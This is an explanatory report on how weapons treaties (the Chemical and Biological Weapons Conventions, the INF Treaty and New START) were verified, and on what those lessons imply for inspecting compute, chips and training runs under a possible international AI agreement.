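Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover only declared sites. If a party suspects another of cheating, Article IX allows it to ask for an explanation through the OPCW's Executive Council and to demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other party's territory. The accused state can't refuse the inspection, and the council can stop it only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope.

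Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors land, and then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. A state that is cheating could therefore have five days to remove evidence, although inspectors can watch the exits and record departing vehicles for much of that time. A 1998 US law also allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a right the convention does not give to any party.

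No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention seems ever to have requested a challenge inspection. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but did not request an inspection. An accuser might have to reveal how it got its information, and if the inspectors found nothing, a guilty state could claim to have been cleared. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, note that challenge inspections go unused when a great power protects the violator. They would therefore have an AI treaty let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

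### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Ships took the chemicals abroad in 2014, and inspectors eventually confirmed that everything Syria had declared had been destroyed.

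But the list had gaps. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) counts 26 issues that inspectors have raised since 2014, of which they had resolved only seven by February 2026. The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared. As further evidence, OPCW investigators found that jets had dropped sarin on the towns of Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, three years after Syria had supposedly given up its sarin. In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had. It did not, and the other parties suspended some of its rights in 2021.

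*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested such an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing three Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma. An inspection would have been easier to defend in law than air strikes, but it might not have found much. A special decision of 2013 already allowed OPCW inspectors to visit almost any site that another party linked to Syria's programme, so their main problem was knowing where to look. They had visited one of the three bombed sites, the Barzah research centre, twice in 2017 and had seen nothing that broke the convention.

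After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors into more sites and handed over documents, and former weapons experts agreed to interviews. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now had information that more than 100 others might have been involved in its chemical weapons program.

Evidence could still disappear before inspectors reached it. In August 2025 the experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo that might have counted as chemical weapons. Partly for security reasons, inspectors could not get there until late January 2026, when the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard. Inspectors saw pieces there that might have come from gas cylinders.

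The Associated Press (2026) reported that inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites in May 2026. Some were the same types as those used at Ghouta in 2013 and in the 2017 attacks, according to Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026). Russia, Assad's former ally, questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame, according to UN News' *Syria*.

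Syria's new government had reason to blame Assad's, but it also acknowledged what inspectors had found. In June it added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to Syria's chemical weapons declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. It regained its OPCW rights in July, and in August it destroyed 42 aerial bombs under OPCW supervision. Inspectors had known since 2014 that the declaration was unreliable, but they did not find the bombs Assad's government had hidden until after it lost power.

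### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union opposed on-site inspections. Western governments accepted a treaty without them, partly because they doubted that germs had much military use.

A party that suspects another can call for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The only such complaint came from Russia in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. Parties also agreed in 1986 to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but many send nothing, and no international body checks what the others send.

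The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s that also made vaccines and medicines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Foreign investigators could not reach the city until after the Soviet Union collapsed. They then mapped where the victims had been when the spores escaped and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

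Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British officials visited several sites in January 1991 and came away believing that the programme was offensive, though their hosts denied it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in detail. That year President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to it, but foreign experts have never inspected Russia's main military biological laboratories.

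Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, blame the failure to detect the Soviet biological weapons programme on a lack of verification and overreliance on states' own reports. The lack of inspections may also have helped the programme continue. Alibek said he and his colleagues had believed the United States was cheating as well. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites and saw that they no longer made weapons.

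### Why the verification protocol failed

From 1995 to 2001, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add inspections. Under the draft, states would have declared their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and some production plants. A new organisation would have sent staff on random visits to declared sites and investigated suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations stopped.

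The US government argued that inspections for biological weapons would expose secrets without catching cheats. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and staff can sterilise it between batches. Because germs multiply, a state can keep a small sample instead of a stockpile. An inspector might therefore find nothing at a site that had made weapons. During inspections, drug companies might lose valuable strains and production methods, and biodefence laboratories might reveal which diseases the country was poorly prepared for.

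Supporters of the protocol answered that its managed-access rules would protect secrets, and that inspections could make cheating harder without catching every violation. UN inspectors caught Iraq cheating. They found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, and could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons. The inspectors needed four years to do this, even with far stronger powers than the protocol would have provided.

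The United States also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 the public learned that the Pentagon had built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials said this was defensive research, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows. The United States would probably have wanted to inspect a similar secret plant in another country.

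The American argument is strong for a small laboratory, which inspectors could easily miss, but weaker for a programme on the Soviet scale, where staff at many large plants would all have had to keep up the same false story.

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the parties set up a working group, which decides by consensus, to strengthen the convention. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had formally or informally agreed 93.5 per cent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft provides for a second working group, on verification. Delegates had agreed on most of what that group would discuss, but had argued over whether any arrangements it produced could be legally binding. The United States had raised questions on this point.

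The agreed parts do not commit anyone until delegates accept the whole report, and the delegates had only one more session, on 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". The convention will still have no inspectors even if delegates accept the report.

The biological threat is also changing. In August, the chair of the BWC working group cited reports that researchers had used AI to design new viruses, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must cover risks from AI as well as threats to agriculture and equipment.

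### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 of them. Each side could visit the other's declared bases at short notice and keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one missile factory.

American inspectors lived beside the factory in Votkinsk, Russia, where workers had assembled the banned SS-20 missile, and Soviet inspectors lived near the Hercules plant in Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. For 13 years, they checked everything leaving the two plants that was large enough to hold a banned missile.

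Votkinsk also made the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. It looked much like the SS-20, so the Americans measured the missile containers and used a large X-ray machine to see inside them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors at missile bases could also measure the neutrons coming from the warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the readings differed, and inspectors could tell the missiles apart without learning how the warheads worked.

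Inspections under the INF treaty ended in 2001, as planned, but the treaty's ban continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The United States said Russia had tested the missile beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test could look lawful alone, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia said the missile could not fly that far. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles, an accusation Washington denied.

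In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's container to foreign officers. The United States stayed away because looking at a container doesn't reveal a missile's range. It gave notice of withdrawal the next month and left the treaty in August 2019, also complaining that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles without limit. American intelligence had found evidence of a violation, but much of it was secret and no inspectors could check it on the ground.

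### Counting warheads under New START

New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Each missile counted for the number of warheads on it, but each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Fifty bombers with room for 16 cruise missiles each added only 50 to the total, although they could carry 800. A country could therefore stay within the limit and still have far more than 1,550 warheads ready to use.

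Under New START, the United States and Russia gave every missile and bomber an identification number and exchanged full lists twice a year. They also notified each other of changes, usually within five days. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory at Votkinsk. The United States had kept monitors at the factory gate until 2009 under an earlier treaty, START I, but New START did not provide for them. Wasil and colleagues think this may have been because permanent monitoring is expensive and the two countries trusted each other more by then.

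Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile. The inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. If a country had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten such checks would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles, and twenty would have about an 88 per cent chance, so a few inspections a year could deter cheating on that scale.

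Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia refused to restart them in August 2022, and in January 2023 the United States declared Russia non-compliant. Russia suspended its participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty had a clause for withdrawal but none for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. The United States then withheld its own data and notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits.

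New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Countries can still use satellites to count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep announcing its long-range missile launches in advance under a separate 1988 agreement.

### What 33 treaties have in common

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for patterns in 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties of 1959 to 2015, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, as the INF Treaty and New START did. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. Two countries can arrange to inspect each other, but nearly 200 would struggle to do so. A neutral body's findings are also harder for an accused state to dismiss as political.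 Institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as the parties did.

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, a blog post from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, Wan, Tefera and colleagues found that nearly 40 per cent of 128 arms control agreements had no oversight. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. These figures show what negotiators chose but don't measure how well it worked.

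Negotiators of a multilateral AI treaty could copy a clause protecting national technical means, such as satellites, from the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed. Article XV forbids parties to interfere with each other's technical means or to hide equipment in ways that impede verification. This casts doubt on Andersson Sundén and colleagues' conclusion that a multilateral AI treaty with such protection would be new. All ten clauses of this kind in the data on the 33 treaties are in bilateral treaties, but the database may leave out the 1990 treaty or classify its clause differently.

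## Why arms control methods fit AI only in part

AI chips have some of the advantages of uranium for an inspector. Developers have trained frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, most of which come from a few design companies, such as Nvidia, and one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC. A state that wants to train such a model has to obtain, house and power the chips. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, governments focus on compute because outsiders can detect it, sellers can withhold it, and regulators can measure it.

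Chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium. Inspectors can count chips exactly because they are separate objects, while a reprocessing plant's accounts always contain some measurement error. But chips give off no radiation, and they leave no particles for inspectors to find after somebody removes them from a building.

### Baker's case for the comparison

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* considers rules on training that uses large numbers of specialised chips. For each obstacle, Baker asks whether nuclear negotiators overcame one at least as difficult. Governments would have to disclose where their data centres are, but nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and Washington and Moscow told each other where they based their missiles. Governments would also worry about letting foreigners near secret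 equipment, but some have let inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuge designs. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

AI inspections have no precedent, but nuclear inspections once had none either. The IAEA began by inspecting research reactors, later extended inspections to all declared facilities, and started looking for undeclared ones only in the 1990s.

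Baker's optimism depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a modest verification system that they can strengthen later. He also thought in 2023 that states would be willing to spend less on verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a lower priority for them. He did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, which an AI treaty would regulate.

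The engineering is still at an early stage. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters on the chips, were the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them, for a total of five and a half to eight years. In that time, chip manufacturing may spread to more companies and countries, which would make the mechanisms harder to impose.

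### IAEA tools and their AI counterparts

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. The IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors collect and with other sources, such as news and trade records, so one source may reveal a false statement in another. Krawec discusses three tools at length and rates how feasible an AI version would be.

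She rates a database of public information highest. The IAEA's software searches news, scientific journals, company announcements and social media for nuclear keywords twice a day, and analysts then confirm or discard what it finds. A similar database for AI could collect information on model releases, patents and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without government permission.

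Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. States already voluntarily send trade data to the IAEA, and AI developers could similarly publish more about their compute use and safety incidents. She gives a low rating to mandatory hardware inventories, the counterpart of the itemised lists of nuclear material that facilities must submit. Data centres would confidentially report their chips, memory and networking equipment, but this would require an international body with the power to demand the lists, and none exists.

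These ratings show how soon each tool could be introduced, not how much it would prove. The public database would cover states outside a treaty as well as parties to it, but it would contain little about a laboratory that publishes nothing. An inventory would give inspectors a figure to check, but even an accurate one would show only which chips a site has. Inspectors would need other evidence of what the chips computed.

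### Where AI differs from nuclear material

The same chips can do lawful and forbidden work. A data centre might train a banned model one month and run a shopping assistant the next. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but they can measure how enriched the plant's output is. An AI treaty could avoid some of this problem by limiting the size of training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would then have to establish how much computing a run used, perhaps with methods that keep the model secret.

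Model weights are also much easier to move than uranium. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can send abroad in under half an hour. Inspectors can detect the theft of 8 kg of plutonium by checking the inventory, but they can't detect copied weights this way because the original is still there. A treaty can deal with this by focusing on training, which takes months and many chips, but inspectors then have to find a forbidden training run before it ends. Serving millions of users with a stolen model still requires a large data centre, though a small group that wants to misuse it might need only a few servers.

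Laboratories in rival countries can measure the same uranium sample and agree on how enriched it is, but they have no instrument that measures how dangerous an AI model is. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, notes that the use of atomic weapons in the Second World War had made their danger clear before governments created the IAEA. Experts still disagree about whether, when and how advanced AI might threaten global security.

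But arms control has often relied on rules that measure danger only roughly. New START, for example, counted every bomber as one warhead, and the treaty worked for years because both sides accepted the rule. Two governments could likewise accept a compute threshold without agreeing on how dangerous a particular model is.

Better algorithms also weaken any compute threshold over time. Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous capability halves every year. If it takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, it will take 1.25 × 10²⁶ in three years, so a run that now needs 100,000 chips for about 290 days would then need 12,500 of the same chips for the same number of days. Governments could lower the threshold, but inspectors would then have to cover more sites and more harmless research. Nuclear inspectors have had a milder version of this problem since centrifuges made it possible to enrich uranium in smaller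 plants, which are easier to hide.

Developers can also improve a model's results without a new training run by giving it more computing time to reason about each answer. In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) therefore treats a large training run as a useful warning sign for now but not as a permanent measure of capability.

Rules on AI can go out of date before governments finish negotiating them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, which is a tenfold increase in about 20 months. Researchers have already recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. As training compute grows, a fixed threshold can stop singling out the largest models, and it can also miss smaller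 models that have become dangerous.

Treaties can include faster ways to change technical details. IAEA member states could approve new inspection technology by majority vote, whereas wider inspection powers needed each state's ratification and took years longer. In 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to its schedules, and the change took effect the next year without a new treaty. An AI treaty could put its thresholds in a similar annex. The United States and China might still want a veto over changes, since a lower threshold could cover projects they had expected to keep outside the rules.

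Hiring inspectors could be difficult too. An experienced IAEA inspector earns roughly $100,000 a year after tax, and frontier developers pay many researchers several times that. An inspector who hopes to work for a developer later may also be reluctant to accuse it. But counting chips and checking seals doesn't take a leading AI researcher, and some specialists accept lower pay for public work. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An inspectorate would need scarce experts mainly to design its tests and judge unusual results, and governments could lend it some.

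### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when both would save money, because inspectors checking compliance would also learn things that could help an enemy attack. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. An agreement has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side does better by exploiting what it learns.

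Iraq under Saddam Hussein is one example. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had people in the inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to visit his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. Iraq mostly obstructed inspections at such sites, and American officials took this as a sign that it still had something to hide.

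A small example shows how these pressures can rule out a deal. Two equally matched rivals promise not to train models above a certain size, and each lets the other inspect. The numbers are invented, and the calculation is simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model. In their model only one side can arm, but they show in an appendix that their main results hold when both can.

Let keeping the agreement be worth 10 to each state. A secret run that succeeds is worth V, and a state that gets caught ends up with 2. If inspectors catch a secret run with probability p, cheating doesn't pay when

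(1 − p)V + 2p ≤ 10, which means p ≥ (V − 10) / (V − 2).

Inspectors also learn where the other side's data centres are, how they get their power and which ones the military uses. Suppose a state that uses this knowledge to sabotage its rival gets a payoff of 6 + sp, where s is how much the inspections expose. It will keep the agreement only if 6 + sp ≤ 10, so p can be at most 4/s.

| Value of a successful secret run (V) | Exposure (s) | Detection needed to deter cheating | Highest detection that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
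|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5 | 50% | 80% | Yes |
| 18 | 10 | 50% | 40% | No |
| 50 | 5 | 83% | 80% | No |
| 50 | 0 | 83% | 100% | Yes |

In the first case, any level of inspection that catches between 50 and 80 per cent of secret runs satisfies both states. In the second, inspections reveal twice as much, so any level strict enough to deter cheating is too dangerous to accept. In the third, the states expect a secret lead in AI to be so valuable that they need more detection than they can safely allow.

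The last case illustrates a surprising result of Coe and Vaynman's theory. If inspections expose nothing of military value, a deal is possible however tempting it is to cheat, because the states can keep making inspections stricter. This assumes that strict enough inspections exist, which is uncertain for AI because researchers might discover a much more efficient training method using only a few chips. If even the best inspections caught only 70 per cent of secret runs, the fourth deal would fail too.

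States can also agree to arms limits without inspectors if they can see enough from outside to judge compliance, as they could under the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. The same governments failed to limit aircraft, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. Britain opposed inspections that might reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes limit how much inspections reveal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities anywhere, at any time, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The final treaty let each side monitor only one factory, and only for 13 years. American equipment at the Soviet factory, in Votkinsk, could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

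Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races they studied account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. These rivals had other reasons to arm, so that figure doesn't show how much spending the danger of inspections caused. Their account of Iraq relies heavily on one scholar's reading of the evidence, and other investigators thought Saddam resisted inspections partly to keep Iran guessing about his weapons. Still, the theory explains why a government with nothing to hide about its training runs might turn inspectors away.

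A neutral inspectorate could help by reporting only whether a state had complied. Both states would have to trust it to report violations honestly and to keep out spies. The UN inspectors in Iraq reportedly failed to keep spies out.

### Two questions about any dual-use technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two variables to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others, given that nearly all have both civilian and military uses. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which depends on factors such as a technology's appearance, where states deploy it and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when military use is hard to distinguish, and that access reveals more unrelated secrets when the technology is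 highly integrated.

They applied the variables to 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the fewest obstacles to a deal | Warships and combat aircraft: deals with no inspections or restricted ones |
| Military use is hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, modern drones and satellites: the "dead zone", where deals usually fail |

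A technology can move between categories, as missiles did. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its long-range missiles in underground silos and launched its space rockets from large, well-known sites. American analysts could then tell them apart, and the two countries limited long-range missiles without inspections.

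By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also damage it, and armed forces and businesses both relied on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military and civilian systems may look alike unless an inspector can examine their inner workings, and AI will have so many uses that even limited access could reveal secrets about other weapons or products. They conclude that attempts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges".

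This is a forecast, because AI was not one of their 24 cases. They studied weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and left out components such as microprocessors. Their forecast is also mainly about military uses of AI, whereas a treaty could limit all very large training runs regardless of who will use the model. Daley places large training clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. Like silos, they are big industrial installations that need a lot of power. But the same cluster can do permitted research, commercial work and secret military work, just as a fermenter can make beer or a biological weapon.

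How well arms control fits AI therefore depends on what a treaty limits. A finished model has many uses and is hard to classify as civilian or military, so Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism seems justified for most rules on military AI. A very large training run is easier to distinguish from ordinary computing. It would also be less integrated with other computing if developers ran it in a separate data centre, but they have commercial reasons to use the same chips for other work.

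For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities. For example, governments might agree not to let AI agents hack each other's hospitals. This would not require inspecting training runs, but a victim could respond only after the damage was done.

### Can better verification make agreement harder?

Daley argues that solving one problem in AI verification can make another worse. His example is an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring. Suppose each data centre reports only its total chip use. An analyst with good AI tools could combine these reports with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements to work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. The inspected state knows this, so it provides less data. The other state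 then becomes less certain that its rival is complying, and opponents of the agreement at home demand stricter checks. Those checks would expose more secrets, which makes the inspected state even more reluctant to share data.

Politicians also have to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Neither number came directly from the science, because seismologists could not determine how much risk a government should accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly treat every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that verification had failed.

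Daley gives a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure its strength, and better technology doesn't always have this effect. In the worked example, the effect depends on s, the amount that inspections expose for a given level of detection. The equipment used under the INF Treaty lowered s because inspectors could use it to answer one question about each missile while learning little else. AI tools that extract more secrets from the same chip records would raise s. Daley's warning therefore applies most strongly to monitoring that collects large amounts of data for others to analyse later, including with AI tools that don't exist yet.

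Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to give inspectors the answer to the compliance question separately from everything else and to let the inspected state check what they collected and kept. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six small verification tasks, but Daley says this does not show that the approach would work for a whole treaty against a hostile state. The approach also would not stop intelligence agencies from combining the results with information from other sources.

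Daley also recommends that governments, companies and independent scientists test verification methods together before negotiators commit to positions. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear test monitoring, and negotiators later used its ideas in the 1996 test-ban treaty. That work took two decades, and he thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.

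## Checking AI computing that a state has declared

Country A has joined the imaginary treaty, declared its data centres and agreed to let inspectors in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work at such sites into three tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that A's models and their outputs came from the computing A says produced them, that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require, and that the chips did no undeclared computing.

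Country B has agreed to none of this. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways of detecting forbidden training runs and data centres into those that need little or no access to the suspected state, those that need its approval, and those that depend on rules about the chips themselves. Almost every method of finding out what chips have computed requires an inspector or a device inside the building, and nobody can put either there without B's consent.

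### Accounting for the chips' time

An inspector can start with how much computing a site could have done:

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose state A declares 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40 per cent of that capacity on average. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the chips do about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. A reports that 60 per cent of this went on serving customers and 35 per cent on small training runs, but it can't explain the other 5 per cent. If the inspectors can confirm the explained part, the unexplained part is about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is roughly 6 per cent of the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is too little for a forbidden run.

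Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, lets others verify it, and shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. The lower the ceiling, the more complete the register must be. A has to account for only 21 per cent of the year's computing to rule out a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but would have to account for 92 per cent if the ceiling were 10²⁶.

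Small gaps at several sites can also add up. If A had 20 such sites and could not explain 5 per cent of the computing at each, the total would be enough for a forbidden run, provided A could train one model across all of them. Because of this possibility, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

The share of the chips' capacity that a job used is hard to determine. Suppose A declares that a job used 30 per cent when it actually used 40 per cent. The job then took only three-quarters of the declared time, and A could use the other quarter for something else. Working out how efficiently a given cluster of chips could have done a given job is one of the open research problems that Baker and colleagues list.

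### Counting chips and visiting sites

The number of chips is easier to check. A registry would give each advanced chip an identity at the factory and track it until it is destroyed, so inspectors would know which chips each owner should have. Ansari thinks a registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Fewer than two dozen plants could make such advanced chips in 2023, which would make registering them easier. But a new registry would not include chips already sold until their owners declared them, and inspectors would lose track of any that smugglers diverted.

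A server can also help to verify a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is less than 1,500 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. An operator can delay a reply but can't speed it up. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. According to Scher and Thiergart, the main danger is that somebody extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Another machine could then answer in its place.

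Site inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. At a small site, a count may be enough. Even at full capacity, 20,000 of A's chips could do only 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so inspectors could rule out a run of 10²⁷ FLOP there within the year without knowing anything about the software.

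At a larger site, inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

### Measuring power

Data centres already meter their electricity. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW. A meter for the whole building shows roughly how hard the chips are working, but not whether they are training AI, because climate simulations and financial models can also use a lot of power for long periods.

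Faster measurements on individual chips reveal more. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, an AI chip for data centres, and took about 200,000 readings a second over 23.4 hours of work. Kimpson fitted a detector only to readings from permitted activity (serving a model or sitting idle), and it raised an alarm when the current stopped resembling those readings.

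This approach spares inspectors from having to guess how an operator will cheat. Two other 2026 studies that Kimpson summarises used detectors trained on labelled examples of AI training and other work. The detectors were 97 and 98 per cent accurate in ordinary tests, but one caught only 43 per cent of a disguised kind of training that was not among its examples.

Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, among permitted work. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

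Kimpson measured this on real hardware, but used only one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a model with a trillion. The tests also didn't include an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off alarms on thousands of chips at once, but nobody has yet tested this at scale.

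The recording of permitted work is the easiest part to attack, because it comes from the operator's own chips. An operator could cheat by running some training while the inspectors record. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level, the monitor missed all of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Leaving out permitted work by mistake can be less harmful. When Kimpson left all idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm almost constantly whenever the chip was idle, which inspectors would notice.

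Even a reliable detector might not show whether a state is training a model. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model produces huge numbers of trial answers, and the chip activity this creates looks much like that of a model answering customers. Verifying a treaty that also limited this stage would require other evidence.

### Watching the network

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to it. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text, but they can't carry the updates fast enough for efficient training.

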